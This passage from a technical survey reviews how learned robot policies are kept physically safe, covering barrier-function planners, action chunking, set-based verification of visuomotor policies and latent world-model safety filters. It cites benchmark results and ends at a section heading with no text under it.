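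Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, measured this gap on a simulated one-legged hopping robot with a limit on its height. The team includes all three developers of SafeFlowMatcher, so they were also testing their own earlier work. (SafeFM applies SafeDiffuser's approach to flow matching.)

| Method | Plans satisfy the barrier | Violation rate in execution | Score | Time per action (ms) |
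|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | yes | 85% | 16.6 | 1,012 |
| SafeFM | yes | 60% | 25.6 | 818 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | yes | 99% | 13.5 | 830 |
| SafeStreamingFlow | yes | 0% | 51.4 | 7.3 |

The new method, SafeStreamingFlow, makes sampling time the same as physical time. The network generates only the next state, a simple feedback controller turns it into a command, and a barrier condition changes the command if necessary. For obstacles, the condition is evaluated two steps ahead, because a command affects the robot's position only through its speed. A 384-step plan needs one optimisation per step, or 384 in total, while a method that corrects every waypoint in each of 256 denoising rounds needs about 98,000.

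The theorems behind these methods therefore make different claims.

| Source | What the theorem claims | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Waypoints become safe during sampling and stay safe, "with almost probability 1" in two of three versions | planned waypoints |
| Dai and colleagues | All final waypoints are safe for any initial noise, if the barrier is valid | planned waypoints |
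| Yang and colleagues | All waypoints reach the safe set within a computable sampling time and stay there | planned waypoints |
| Gadginmath and colleagues | The final sample is safe for every sequence of noise | generated sample |
| Jang and colleagues | The state stays safe if it starts in a suitable set and the filter finds a solution at every step | motion of a model in discrete time |
| Nath and colleagues | The state stays safe and reaches the goal in 100 steps, from a whole box of starting states | motion of a model in discrete time |

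Jang and colleagues do not prove that their filter always has a solution. In the largest maze, the filter sometimes had no solution, and a few runs violated the barrier. A model error can also break the guarantee. On one simulated racetrack, the method planned without measuring the car's actual state, and 20% of runs violated the barrier although every plan satisfied it.

All their tests were in simulation. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on a physical robot arm. The method guides the denoising with barrier functions and refines the trajectory at each step with model predictive control.

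In a simulated warehouse, SafeStreamingFlow with feedback reached the goal in 51 of 100 runs, with one violation after the planned horizon ended. RRT*, a classical planner that searches a map, reached the goal in 56 runs with no violations.

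## An action chunk: how far a small camera shift can move it

SafeStreamingFlow generates one state at a time, so it can apply a barrier condition before every command. A policy that emits action chunks commits to a whole block of commands from one image.

Suppose the car is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, so h = d − v²/10 = 2. If the policy emits ten actions of 0.05 seconds each, all zero, the car coasts at constant speed for half a second and moves half a metre closer to the wall during each action.

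| Actions completed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| h (m) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

After the fourth action, the car has barely enough room to stop before the wall. When the policy receives its next image, the car is 7 metres from the wall and needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s even under full braking.

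This chunk would pass a check of the starting state, because h is positive there. It can also pass the CBF condition. With α = 5, the condition at 12 metres is u ≤ 0, which coasting satisfies. By the second action the condition is u ≤ −1.25, but nobody checks it again. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that continuous-time guarantees do not automatically extend to sampled or delayed execution. It describes giving each chunk an expiry time, after which the robot needs a new check or a fallback.

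Another option is to impose the condition on the whole chunk before the robot starts it. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) does this for π₀, a vision-language-action policy. In its demonstration, the filtered arm goes around a bottle that the unfiltered arm knocks over. Filters designed for single actions work poorly on chunks because, according to *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), they either make the robot stop at every waypoint or leave out intermediate actions. That paper's method instead lays a smooth path through the chunk and controls how fast the robot moves along it.

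### Why policies run chunks at all

Even if frequent checks are safer, policies often perform worse when queried at every step. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trace this mainly to the demonstrations. Human demonstrators pause, hesitate and remember what they have just tried, but most policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. Those frames don't show how long the robot has been paused, so a policy that imitates a pause may hover indefinitely. Executing a long chunk of actions before querying the policy again carries the robot past the pause.

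To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks and varied how many actions the robot executed per query, from 1 to 15. An intermediate number worked best with human demonstrations, but one action per query worked best when the demonstrations came from a script that used only information available to the policy. When they added pauses and repeated alignment attempts to the script for a furniture-assembly task, executing several actions per query became useful again.

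Giving the policy more frames as input also helped. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations that included the pauses, the best policies took 12 to 20 frames as input and ran fewer than four actions per query. They succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which ran six actions per query.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports another substitute for executing chunks. On 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an old image, did as well as one that executed chunks. The human's action was easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier. This doesn't help with safety, because such a policy never acts on a fresh image. By contrast, *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) points out that the first action in a chunk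 uses the newest observation and only the last uses the oldest.

Long blind execution may therefore be avoidable, but it is common for now. Zeng and colleagues cite state-of-the-art policies that run for 0.5 to 1 second between queries. Developers usually choose the number of executed actions by hand. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) instead estimates this number for each chunk from the network's attention weights, which shortens execution when the robot grasps or places something. A safety proof for such a policy would have to cover the longest execution the method allows.

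### How an error spreads between queries

If the car's policy brakes 1 m/s² too weakly throughout a chunk, then after ten actions the car is 0.5 m/s too fast and 12.5 centimetres too far forward. After twenty, it is 1 m/s too fast and 50 centimetres too far forward. Doubling the chunk length doubles the speed error and quadruples the position error. A longer chunk also has more outputs to bound. For a typical robot arm, one action has 7 numbers and a chunk of ten has 70.

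In some machines, called open-loop stable, small deviations die out without any correction. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that fairly short chunks prevent errors from compounding exponentially in such machines.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested that assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. He altered the first action by a typical prediction error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured how far the robot's motion departed from the original. In 40% to 85% of states, depending on the task and how he collected the states, the error grew fast enough to at least double over 8 steps. It shrank at a comparable rate in at most 7% of states. The growth is usually fastest in the first few steps and then levels off, so over 24 steps only 3%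 to 31% of states showed clear growth.

Replanning at every step often stopped the error from growing but rarely made it shrink. Goyal suggests that policies need explicit training in recovering from errors, because imitating successful demonstrations provides little of it.

Bounding the states therefore requires more than a bound on the actions, and even the action bound is hard to get for a policy that takes camera images as input.

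### Carrying a set through part of the policy

Cameras on robots move slightly during use, for example because a mount slips or warms up. A one-degree rotation shifts the apparent position of an object a metre away by about 1.7 centimetres. The policy may then output a different action chunk for the same scene.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, bound how different the chunk can be. They don't try to bound the image encoder, because the bounds would be expensive and too loose after so many layers. Instead they freeze it and start the set calculation behind it:

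1. The encoder turns the images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera into 1,024 numbers.
2. A single linear layer, the bottleneck, compresses these to 32 numbers.
3. A box around the 32 numbers represents the effect of a camera shift. Its half-width is 0.24, the 95th percentile of the largest change in any of the numbers when the researchers shifted the camera in held-out states.
4. The box, written as a zonotope, passes through the rest of the policy, which also receives the robot's joint data and the task.
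5. The result is a zonotope that encloses every possible chunk of ten steps with seven numbers each, six for the motion of the hand and one for the gripper.

Undecided ReLUs loosen the enclosure, as they do in a learned dynamics model. If the input x lies between −1 and 1, the true output lies between 0 and 1, but the zonotope rule replaces the output with 0.5x + 0.25 and an error of up to 0.25 either way, which widens the range to between −0.5 and 1. Hundreds of such units in a row can make the enclosure useless.

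Set-based training makes the size of the enclosure part of the training loss. Each possible output in the set gets its own gradient, which pulls it towards the centre. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) developed the technique with zonotopes, and *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extended it to control policies. The resulting policies remained verifiable under input errors up to nine times as large as was possible for policies trained in the standard way. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, looks for individual bad inputs and trains on those, so it can miss others.

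Huang and colleagues minimise

imitation error + λ · max(0, width − target),

where width is the enclosure's largest half-width relative to the size of the original chunk. The weight λ rises while the width exceeds the target and falls once it is below. Only the part of the policy behind the bottleneck changes during this training, so the box from step 3 stays the same.

### What the policy had to give up

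The policy is a modified version of VITA, which Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed for speed. It is a flow-matching policy, but the flow starts from image features instead of random noise. The same observation therefore always produces the same chunk, and the verifier doesn't have to cover the random numbers that made the motion planner in the previous section so hard to bound. VITA's flow can also run on a small fully connected network. Huang and colleagues still had to simplify it:

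- **ReLU instead of GELU.** GELU is a smooth curve, so every unit loosens the enclosure, not just the undecided ones.
- **BatchNorm instead of LayerNorm.** LayerNorm rescales values by an amount that depends on the current input. After training, BatchNorm uses fixed amounts, which the program can merge into the neighbouring weights.
- **One flow step instead of six.** With a single step, the flow adds a network's output to its input once. What remains is close to an ordinary feed-forward network.
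- **A frozen encoder and a narrow bottleneck.** Gao and colleagues train the encoder together with the flow. Here it keeps the weights it learned from ordinary photographs, and 32 numbers have to carry everything the policy knows about the images.

The bottleneck was restrictive but necessary. When Huang and colleagues applied set-based training directly to the 1,024 image features, the enclosures became small, but the best policy completed only about half its runs. With tighter targets, no run succeeded.

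### One degree and one millimetre

The main test uses one task from LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks. The arm has to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close the drawer. The researchers rotated the fixed camera by up to 1° about each of three axes and moved it by up to 1 millimetre along each, choosing every value uniformly at random.

For each starting configuration, they drew one shifted camera position and compared the policy's chunks from the original and shifted positions in 16 stored states. The configuration's score is the largest difference in any motion command at any step. The second largest of 200 such scores is the 99% conformal bound, as it was for the car's distance estimate, and they call it the reachable-action radius. In 100 further starting configurations, at least 99% of the scores stayed within this radius.

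A policy that ignores the camera has a radius of zero but is useless. Huang and colleagues therefore require a policy to succeed in at least 85% of runs, both with the original camera position and with shifted ones. They trained each policy three times, with these results.

| Training | Radius, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.231 | 0.181 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
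| Penalty for differing actions on shifted images | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| Adversarial | 0.173 (failed the 85% test) | 0.138 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| Set-based | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.077 | 0.111 |

Set-based training gave the smallest radius every time. Huang and colleagues report a 2.09-fold improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, which is the median of the three ratios. The ratio of the two medians in the table is only 1.7. The effect looks real, because the improvement was between 1.7-fold and 2.2-fold at the 90% level, where the bound depends less on one or two extreme scores.

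Some of this reduction is possible without set-based training. In a separate comparison, the average radius was 0.301 after training on images that were only rotated and displaced in the picture plane, and 0.171 after training on images from shifted cameras. Adding set-based training reduced it further, to 0.101.

Larger networks did better, with radii of 0.105, 0.060 and 0.034 for three sizes. This is encouraging because bounds usually get looser as networks grow. However, the three policies also had different training targets, so network size may not be the cause.

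### The enclosure and the strongest attack

The radius comes from sampled camera positions. The zonotope gives a stronger guarantee because it encloses the chunks for every point in the 32-dimensional box. To check how tight the enclosure is, Huang and colleagues searched the same box for the input that changes the chunk most. The largest possible change must lie between the change caused by the strongest attack they found and the half-width of the enclosure.

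After set-based training, the attacks changed a command by 0.10 to 0.19, while the enclosures had half-widths of 1.7 to 3.3. The median ratio of half-width to attack-induced change was about 16. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attacks changed a command by 0.62 to 0.76, and the half-widths were between 321 and 691. The ratio was above 500 for all three alternatives to set-based training. Adversarial training made the policy harder to attack but still left enclosures with half-widths of 171 to 506.

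A factor of 16 is far better than 500, but the enclosure is still too wide to be very useful. The robot simulator behind LIBERO takes commands between −1 and 1 by default, so an enclosure that allows a command to change by 1.7 in either direction excludes almost nothing.

### Ten tasks, few competent policies

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on all ten tasks, with one training run per method and task. Both methods used training images that were rotated and shifted in the picture plane. The radius shrank by a median factor of 2.03, but most of the policies were not good enough for this to matter. Only three policies with set-based training and one without it passed the 85% test.

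| Task | Success without set-based training (original / shifted camera) | Success with it | Radius without | Radius with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moka pot on stove | 84% / 90% | 92% / 96% | 0.147 | 0.089 |
| Bowl in drawer | 98% / 100% | 94% / 92% | 0.250 | 0.293 |
| Book in caddy | 96% / 84% | 96% / 92% | 0.163 | 0.050 |
| Soup and cheese in basket | 78% / 66% | 48% / 62% | 0.430 | 0.084 |
| Mug in microwave | 78% / 74% | 60% / 62% | 0.161 | 0.053 |

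The bowl task is the only one that both policies passed, and set-based training made the radius slightly larger there. On the moka pot and book tasks, the policy trained without it failed, with 42 successes in 50 runs under one of the two conditions. One more success on each task would have been enough to pass, so passing three tasks with set-based training and one without is only weak evidence that the training helps.

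The radius shrank most on the soup and cheese task, from 0.430 to 0.084, but success on that task with the original camera position also fell, from 78% to 48%. With the camera in that position, success fell on six of the ten tasks. The smaller radius may therefore come partly from policies responding less to what they see, including things they need to see to do the task.

### Why the guarantee is statistical

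The set calculation starts at the bottleneck, so it would be a proof about camera shifts only if someone also showed that every shift within 1° and 1 millimetre keeps the 32 numbers inside the box. That requires bounds on how the image changes and how the encoder's output changes in response, which this method was designed to avoid computing. The box is only an estimate from samples, and in one of the three runs the numbers fell outside it in 24% of the test configurations.

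The final guarantee comes from conformal prediction and doesn't use the zonotope. Conformal prediction would give a valid radius for any policy, however it was trained, and set-based training only helps make that radius smaller. Huang and colleagues do prove a link between the two methods, by calculating an enclosure for the change observed in each sample. The resulting 99% bound has a median of about 1.9 for their policies, compared with a directly measured radius of 0.111.

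The guarantee is an average over camera positions as well as starting configurations. If a mount slips by a full degree and stays there, all later runs share that unfavourable position, and more than 1% of them may exceed the radius. The guarantee also applies only to shifts drawn from the same distribution as those in the calibration, so it doesn't cover a slip of two degrees or a change in lighting.

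### A small deviation from a dangerous chunk

The radius measures the distance from the nominal chunk, the one the policy would emit with the camera in its original position. The method does not show that the nominal chunk is safe.

Suppose the car's policy has a radius of 0.1 m/s², and its nominal chunk at 12 metres is to coast. Braking at 0.1 m/s² for the whole half second, the most the radius allows, only raises the final h from −3 to −2.9, and the car still hits the wall.

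The same radius becomes useful if the nominal chunk is full braking. The shifted camera can weaken the braking to 4.9 m/s² at worst, so h ends at 1.91 instead of 2 and stays positive throughout. But this proof also requires that the nominal chunk is safe from this state and that the car responds to its brakes as the equations predict. An arm pushing a bowl into a drawer has no formula as simple as the stopping distance, and Goyal found that a small error in a command often grows over the next few steps.

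At each of the 16 stored states, the comparison starts with the robot in the same place under both camera positions. In a real run, a slightly different chunk leaves the robot in a slightly different place, and the policy computes the next chunk from there, still with the shifted camera. The radius limits the change in each chunk at the stored states but not the drift that builds up over many chunks. It also leaves out the gripper, so it would not increase if a camera shift made the arm drop the bowl.

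## A barrier function learned inside a world model

A formula for the states in which an open bag of sweets is bound to spill would have to include the position of every sweet and the stiffness of the bag, most of which a camera can't measure. But a person can easily label photographs by whether they show sweets on the table. Engineers can train a safety filter on these labels if the filter works on the latent state, a world model's compressed version of what the robot observes.

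*LS3* (2021) was an early version of this idea. It trains a classifier to recognise latent states from which the robot has completed its task before, and counts them as safe because the robot can complete the task again.

### From labelled images to a filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a filter that looks further ahead:

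1. An encoder turns camera images and readings such as joint angles into a latent state z.
2. A transition model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action.
3. A failure classifier ℓ(z) learns from labelled images to be positive when nothing has gone wrong and negative after a failure.
4. A value function V(z) estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure.
5. The filter predicts z′ for the proposed action. If V(z′) is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it follows a safety policy that chooses the action with the highest V(z′).

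The value function should satisfy

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)}.

V is therefore the smallest value ℓ will take from now on if the robot acts as well as it can. For the car and the wall, with ℓ = d, V is the familiar h = d − v²/10. At 9 metres and 10 m/s, ℓ is 9 but V is −1, because the car has not hit the wall but can no longer stop in time. If V(z) ≥ 0, some action keeps V nonnegative, so an exact V is a discrete-time barrier function.

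This calculation is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Engineers usually do it on a grid, which is impossible with the 544 latent numbers in one of the tests. Nakamura and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning (trial and error) inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills while it learns.

To make the learning converge, they add a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

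V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)}.

The discount makes distant failures count less. Suppose ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 from then on. Then k steps before the failure, V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, this is positive for k ≥ 14, so the filter would treat the state as safe until 13 steps before the failure, even though the failure was already unavoidable. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 would move the warning to 20 steps before the failure. Nakamura and colleagues use thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, which they say allow for numerical errors and delays.

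### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

The first test of the filter used a problem with a known solution, in which a simulated car moves at constant speed and has to steer around a disc. The world model learned from 2,000 trajectories with random actions. Compared with the exact solution, the filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 starting states in which the car could avoid the disc, the learned safety policy succeeded in 240. A policy trained on the car's true state succeeded in 246, so working from images reduced the success rate only slightly in this test.

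In the second test, a simulated robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. It may touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a problem only at step 28, when they had fallen. The comparison over 50 runs includes SQRL, a filter that intervenes when the estimated risk of failure exceeds a chosen limit.

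| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter and the stricter version of SQRL differ by only one toppling run, but SQRL left most runs unfinished. The drop from 18 toppling runs without a filter to 10 with the filter may be due to chance. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would still appear in more than one comparison in ten.

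The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 trajectories with random actions, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag without spilling, and 150 with spills. The researchers labelled the failures by hand. To get a policy that spilled often, they trained one on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't make a good policy spill more. That policy lost a single sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

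The filter still prevented spills when the bag was green or purple, or when a black cloth covered the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognises the new bags as similar objects, but that the transition model cannot predict how they move.

### Training a barrier certificate on latent states

Anand and Kolathaya (2025), in *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, train a barrier certificate B and a controller together. Their world model uses DINOv2, the same pretrained image encoder as in the Skittles test, and learned from 50,000 random transitions. They then collected about 250 trajectories with a simple reference controller. B should be at most zero on safe states and positive on unsafe ones, so the training loss includes

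- max(0, B) for each safe sample and max(0, −B) for each unsafe one;
- a penalty if B rises along safe recorded motion or falls along unsafe motion;
- max(0, B(z′) − B(z)), where z′ is the predicted state after the controller's action;
- the squared difference between the controller's action and the reference action.

The first three terms are all zero if B = 0 everywhere, but that function certifies nothing. Nakamura and colleagues prevent this trivial solution in their classifier by requiring a margin on both sides of zero. Anand and Kolathaya's plots show that their training did separate safe from unsafe states.

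They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated car avoiding an obstacle. Both hazards have simple formulas, and the labels came from the simulator's true state, so these tests don't show the main advantage of a latent space. They report no failure rates and compare the car's path with the reference controller's only in a plot. They state that the method provides no formal guarantee.

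### When the world model is wrong

Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, warn that faulty predictions can be catastrophic for machines such as self-driving cars. They are a particular problem for a latent filter because V learns from the same predictions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example in which a car drives into a forbidden region that is missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly reappear in a safe place, so driving into the region appears to lead to safety.

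Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where they have seen enough data. Disagreement beyond the random variation that each network predicts gives an uncertainty u, and the failure margin becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. Any transition with u above u_max counts as a failure, so V also learns to avoid situations that lead to such transitions.

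The uncertainty estimate has to cover the transition, not just the predicted state, because a world model can turn an unfamiliar input into a prediction that looks familiar. In a test where the data never entered the forbidden region, a filter based only on the latent state detected 56% of unsafe states, while UNISafe detected 95%.

Conformal prediction sets u_max from held-out trajectories. For new trajectories from the same distribution as the training data, this limits how many familiar transitions the filter flags as unfamiliar. It does not limit missed hazards, because there are no examples of unfamiliar transitions to calibrate on. When Seo and colleagues raised u_max by 0.3, the share of unsafe states recognised fell from 95% to 43%.

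They also tested the filter from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting random variation as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

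UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the earlier filter, but it replaced five times as many actions, and one run in five still failed. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, by replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. It again led to fewer failures than the filter without uncertainty.

Several networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) therefore uses errors measured during operation. It compares the predicted latent state with the one computed from the next observation, builds a set of plausible errors, and uses the lowest value of V that those errors allow.

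### Conditions for a proof about the machine

In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, a barrier function h on latent states also keeps the physical system safe. Such a proof needs four things when the system uses images and a learned classifier.

A latent safety filter needs an encoder that keeps safety-relevant facts, because if a safe and an unsafe state share a latent state, the filter must treat both as unsafe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies how cautious this makes the filter. It compares three ways of using safety labels: training a classifier on a finished world model, adding the labels to the world model's training loss, and training a separate encoder on the labels. A classifier on a finished world model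 cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. Some facts are missing from the encoder's input, such as whether an opaque bag is sealed inside.

**A bound on the prediction error.** As with a learned dynamics model, the proof needs a certified error ε, here measured in latent distance. If h changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, its real rate of change can be lower than predicted by Lε. The barrier condition then guarantees only

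dh/dt ≥ −αh − Lε.

With L = 2, ε = 0.1 and α = 1, h can fall no lower than −0.2, because at that value the right-hand side is zero. The proof works if all latent states with h ≥ −0.2 are safe. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) controls L by limiting how much each layer of its barrier network can amplify a difference between inputs.

Lutkus and colleagues start from a known set of unsafe states. When a classifier trained on images estimates that set instead, safety also depends on the classifier being correct. If it classifies a spill as safe, even a perfect barrier function will allow the spill.

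**The barrier condition must hold at every reachable latent state.** Checking the training samples is not enough, for the same reason as with a neural CBF on physical states. A box around all latent states would include many that no real image produces, and the world model's predictions for these mean little. Nakamura and colleagues faced this problem even in training, so they started each imagined run for the car from a recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps. A proof would need the set of latent states that real images can produce, which is as hard to describe as the set of images itself. Splitting the latent space into small boxes is also infeasible, since the Skittles filter's latent state has 98,304 numbers.

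### Checking a set of latent states

*From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this check rigorous. In its simulation, a quadrotor has to carry a load on a rod through a gate 1.2 metres wide and high. The encoder compresses 16 physical state variables, not images, into 8 latent numbers. Three linear functions of these numbers represent vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the swing of the load.

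The quadrotor has only an estimate of its state, so Wu and colleagues enclose the possible states in a zonotope and pass it through the encoder with sound bounds. They then use each function's lowest value over the resulting set. Suppose the vertical clearance function is 0.05 at the estimated state and can be up to 0.07 lower elsewhere in the set. The lowest value is −0.02, so the filter intervenes even though the estimate alone looks safe. A full control step takes 0.92 milliseconds.

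The quadrotor passed the gate in all five test scenarios with this method, in two with a fixed safety margin, and in one with the estimated state alone. The fixed margin of 0.031 was too small for vertical clearance, where the average gap was 0.070, and too large for swing, where the average gap was 0.006. In 4.1% of 3,324 evaluations, the estimate looked safe but the set did not. Wu and colleagues call these blind spots, but some may be false alarms because the set is an over-approximation.

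The calculation is sound only as far as the encoder. In 547 test steps near the gate, the largest latent prediction error was 2.46, though this is not a proven bound. Once the calculation allows for an error of this size, the margins for the three functions are −2.33, −1.48 and −0.67. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that safety in the latent model therefore does not yet imply certified safety for the quadrotor.

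### What each paper establishes

| Source | Encoder keeps the relevant facts | Latent prediction error | Failure classifier | Barrier or value condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and Kolathaya | assumed, with a plot as support | reduced in training, no bound | labels from the simulator's true state, learned by B itself | penalised on samples |
| Nakamura and colleagues | assumed | no bound, tested through the robot's behaviour | estimated from labelled images | approximated, checked against an exact solution only for the car |
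| Seo and colleagues | assumed | estimated from disagreement, with a statistical limit on false alarms only | estimated, with unfamiliar transitions added as failures | approximated |
| Wu and colleagues | estimated, though the enclosure of the encoder's output is proved | estimated from samples, too large for a guarantee | three functions fitted to hand-designed safety measures | checked at each step over the current latent set, not over all reachable states |
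| Lutkus and colleagues | a condition of the theorem | a condition of the theorem | not needed, because the unsafe set is known | a condition of the theorem |

Lutkus and colleagues prove that the four conditions imply physical safety, but no method in the table proves that all four hold for a robot that works from camera images.

### Why use a filter without a proof?

Nakamura and colleagues' filter prevented spills that nobody knows how to describe with a hand-written constraint. When a person controlled the arm remotely, the filter stopped them from pulling the bag up sharply by its closed end and slowed them down when they moved it from side to side, but did not intervene when they lifted it by its open end. A speed limit for the hand could not reproduce this behavior, and a minimum distance from the bag would make the task impossible. For such a task, the realistic alternative to a learned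 filter is often to have no filter.

The same filter also worked with a human operator and two different policies, without retraining. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user choose a new constraint during operation by supplying an image of what the robot should avoid.

This defence is strongest when failures do little harm. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the filter can only prevent outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data has to include some failures. Researchers can spill sweets 150 times, but they can't collect 150 examples of a robot injuring someone. Engineers can still use a conventional barrier function for hazards with a known formula, such as the arm getting too close to a person, and add a learned filter for spills.

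## Choosing a safe action chunk by looking ahead

When a safety filter rejects an action, the robot needs another one to take. Latent safety filters hand control to a learned safety policy. Many vision-language-action policies provide alternatives more simply, because they start from random numbers and produce a different action chunk for each draw. The robot can sample several chunks for the same image, predict the outcome of each, and run one that looks safe.

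Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, examines how good those predictions have to be. The study is a workshop paper by one independent researcher, and its experiments are all in simulation. Bolla can therefore use an exact copy of the simulator as a perfect world model, then replace it with worse ones.

### Sixteen chunks and an exact copy

Each chunk has ten actions and lasts half a second. The robot runs the first five, then queries the policy again. At each of these decisions, the filter does the following:

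1. Sample 16 chunks. The first, the nominal chunk, is the one the policy would run without a filter.
2. Save the simulator's state, run the nominal chunk in the copy, and restore the state. If the chunk violates no safety constraint, the robot executes it.
3. Otherwise, simulate the other 15 chunks and pick the one with the fewest violations.
4. If all 16 violate a constraint, simulate two fallback motions as well. One lifts the hand by about 2 centimetres, and the other also moves it about 1.2 centimetres away from the nearest object that is not part of the task. The robot runs a fallback if it causes fewer violations than the best chunk.

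In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) count an episode as unsafe if an object that is not part of the task moves more than 5 millimetres, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, the arm hits itself, or a carried object tilts more than 15° (30° on LIBERO-10). They based the force limit on a specification for robots that work beside people, and chose 5 millimetres to separate a push from a touch. The limits are stand-ins for use in a simulator, and meeting them does not certify a policy as safe on hardware. Fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of their LIBERO tasks still violated at least one constraint in 18% to 28% of episodes.

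Bolla ran each episode with and without the filter, using the same task, layout and random numbers.

| Policy | Tasks | Pairs | Gain in safety rate (points) | Episodes made safe | Made unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | LIBERO-Spatial | 400 | 11.5 | 46 | 0 |
| π₀.₅ | LIBERO-10 | 200 | 23.5 | 50 | 3 |
| π₀-FAST | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 12.6 | 64 | 1 |
| π₀-FAST | LIBERO-10 | 500 | 23.0 | 122 | 7 |
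| SmolVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 14.8 | 74 | 0 |
| π₀.₅ | LIBERO-Plus, spatial tasks | 210 | 15.7 | 33 | 0 |
| π₀.₅ | LIBERO-Plus, long tasks | 210 | 25.7 | 55 | 1 |

LIBERO-Plus perturbs the original tasks, so the gain does not depend on familiar scenes. On three kitchen tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the gain was 30.8 points, but most of it came from one task that π₀.₅ completed in fewer than 9% of unfiltered runs.

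The filter somewhat reduces task success. For π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10, the safety rate rose from 70.5% to 94.0% while success fell from 88% to 83%. In every other comparison, success changed by less than three points. The share of LIBERO-10 episodes that were both safe and successful still rose, from 62% to 81.5%, because many of the successes without the filter were unsafe.

### Half a second is a short horizon

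Even with perfect predictions, 6% of those LIBERO-10 episodes stayed unsafe. This may be partly because the filter checks for violations only within the next half second. For the car at 12 metres and 10 m/s, a coasting chunk covers 5 metres without a collision, so this filter would accept it. It would accept coasting again at 9.5 and 7 metres and first reject it at 4.5 metres, when the car needs 10 metres to stop. A filter with a backup controller avoids this problem by requiring every accepted path to end in a region where the machine can stay safe.

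*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) looks further ahead. At one early decision per episode, its method simulates four continuations each for the current action and up to two alternatives, then takes the action most likely to lead to a safe completion. On a fetching task, the share of safe successes rose from 27.91% to 30.23%, while overall success did not change. The paper calls this comparison exploratory, and simulating to the end of a task at every decision would take far more computation.

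### Detecting danger and ranking actions

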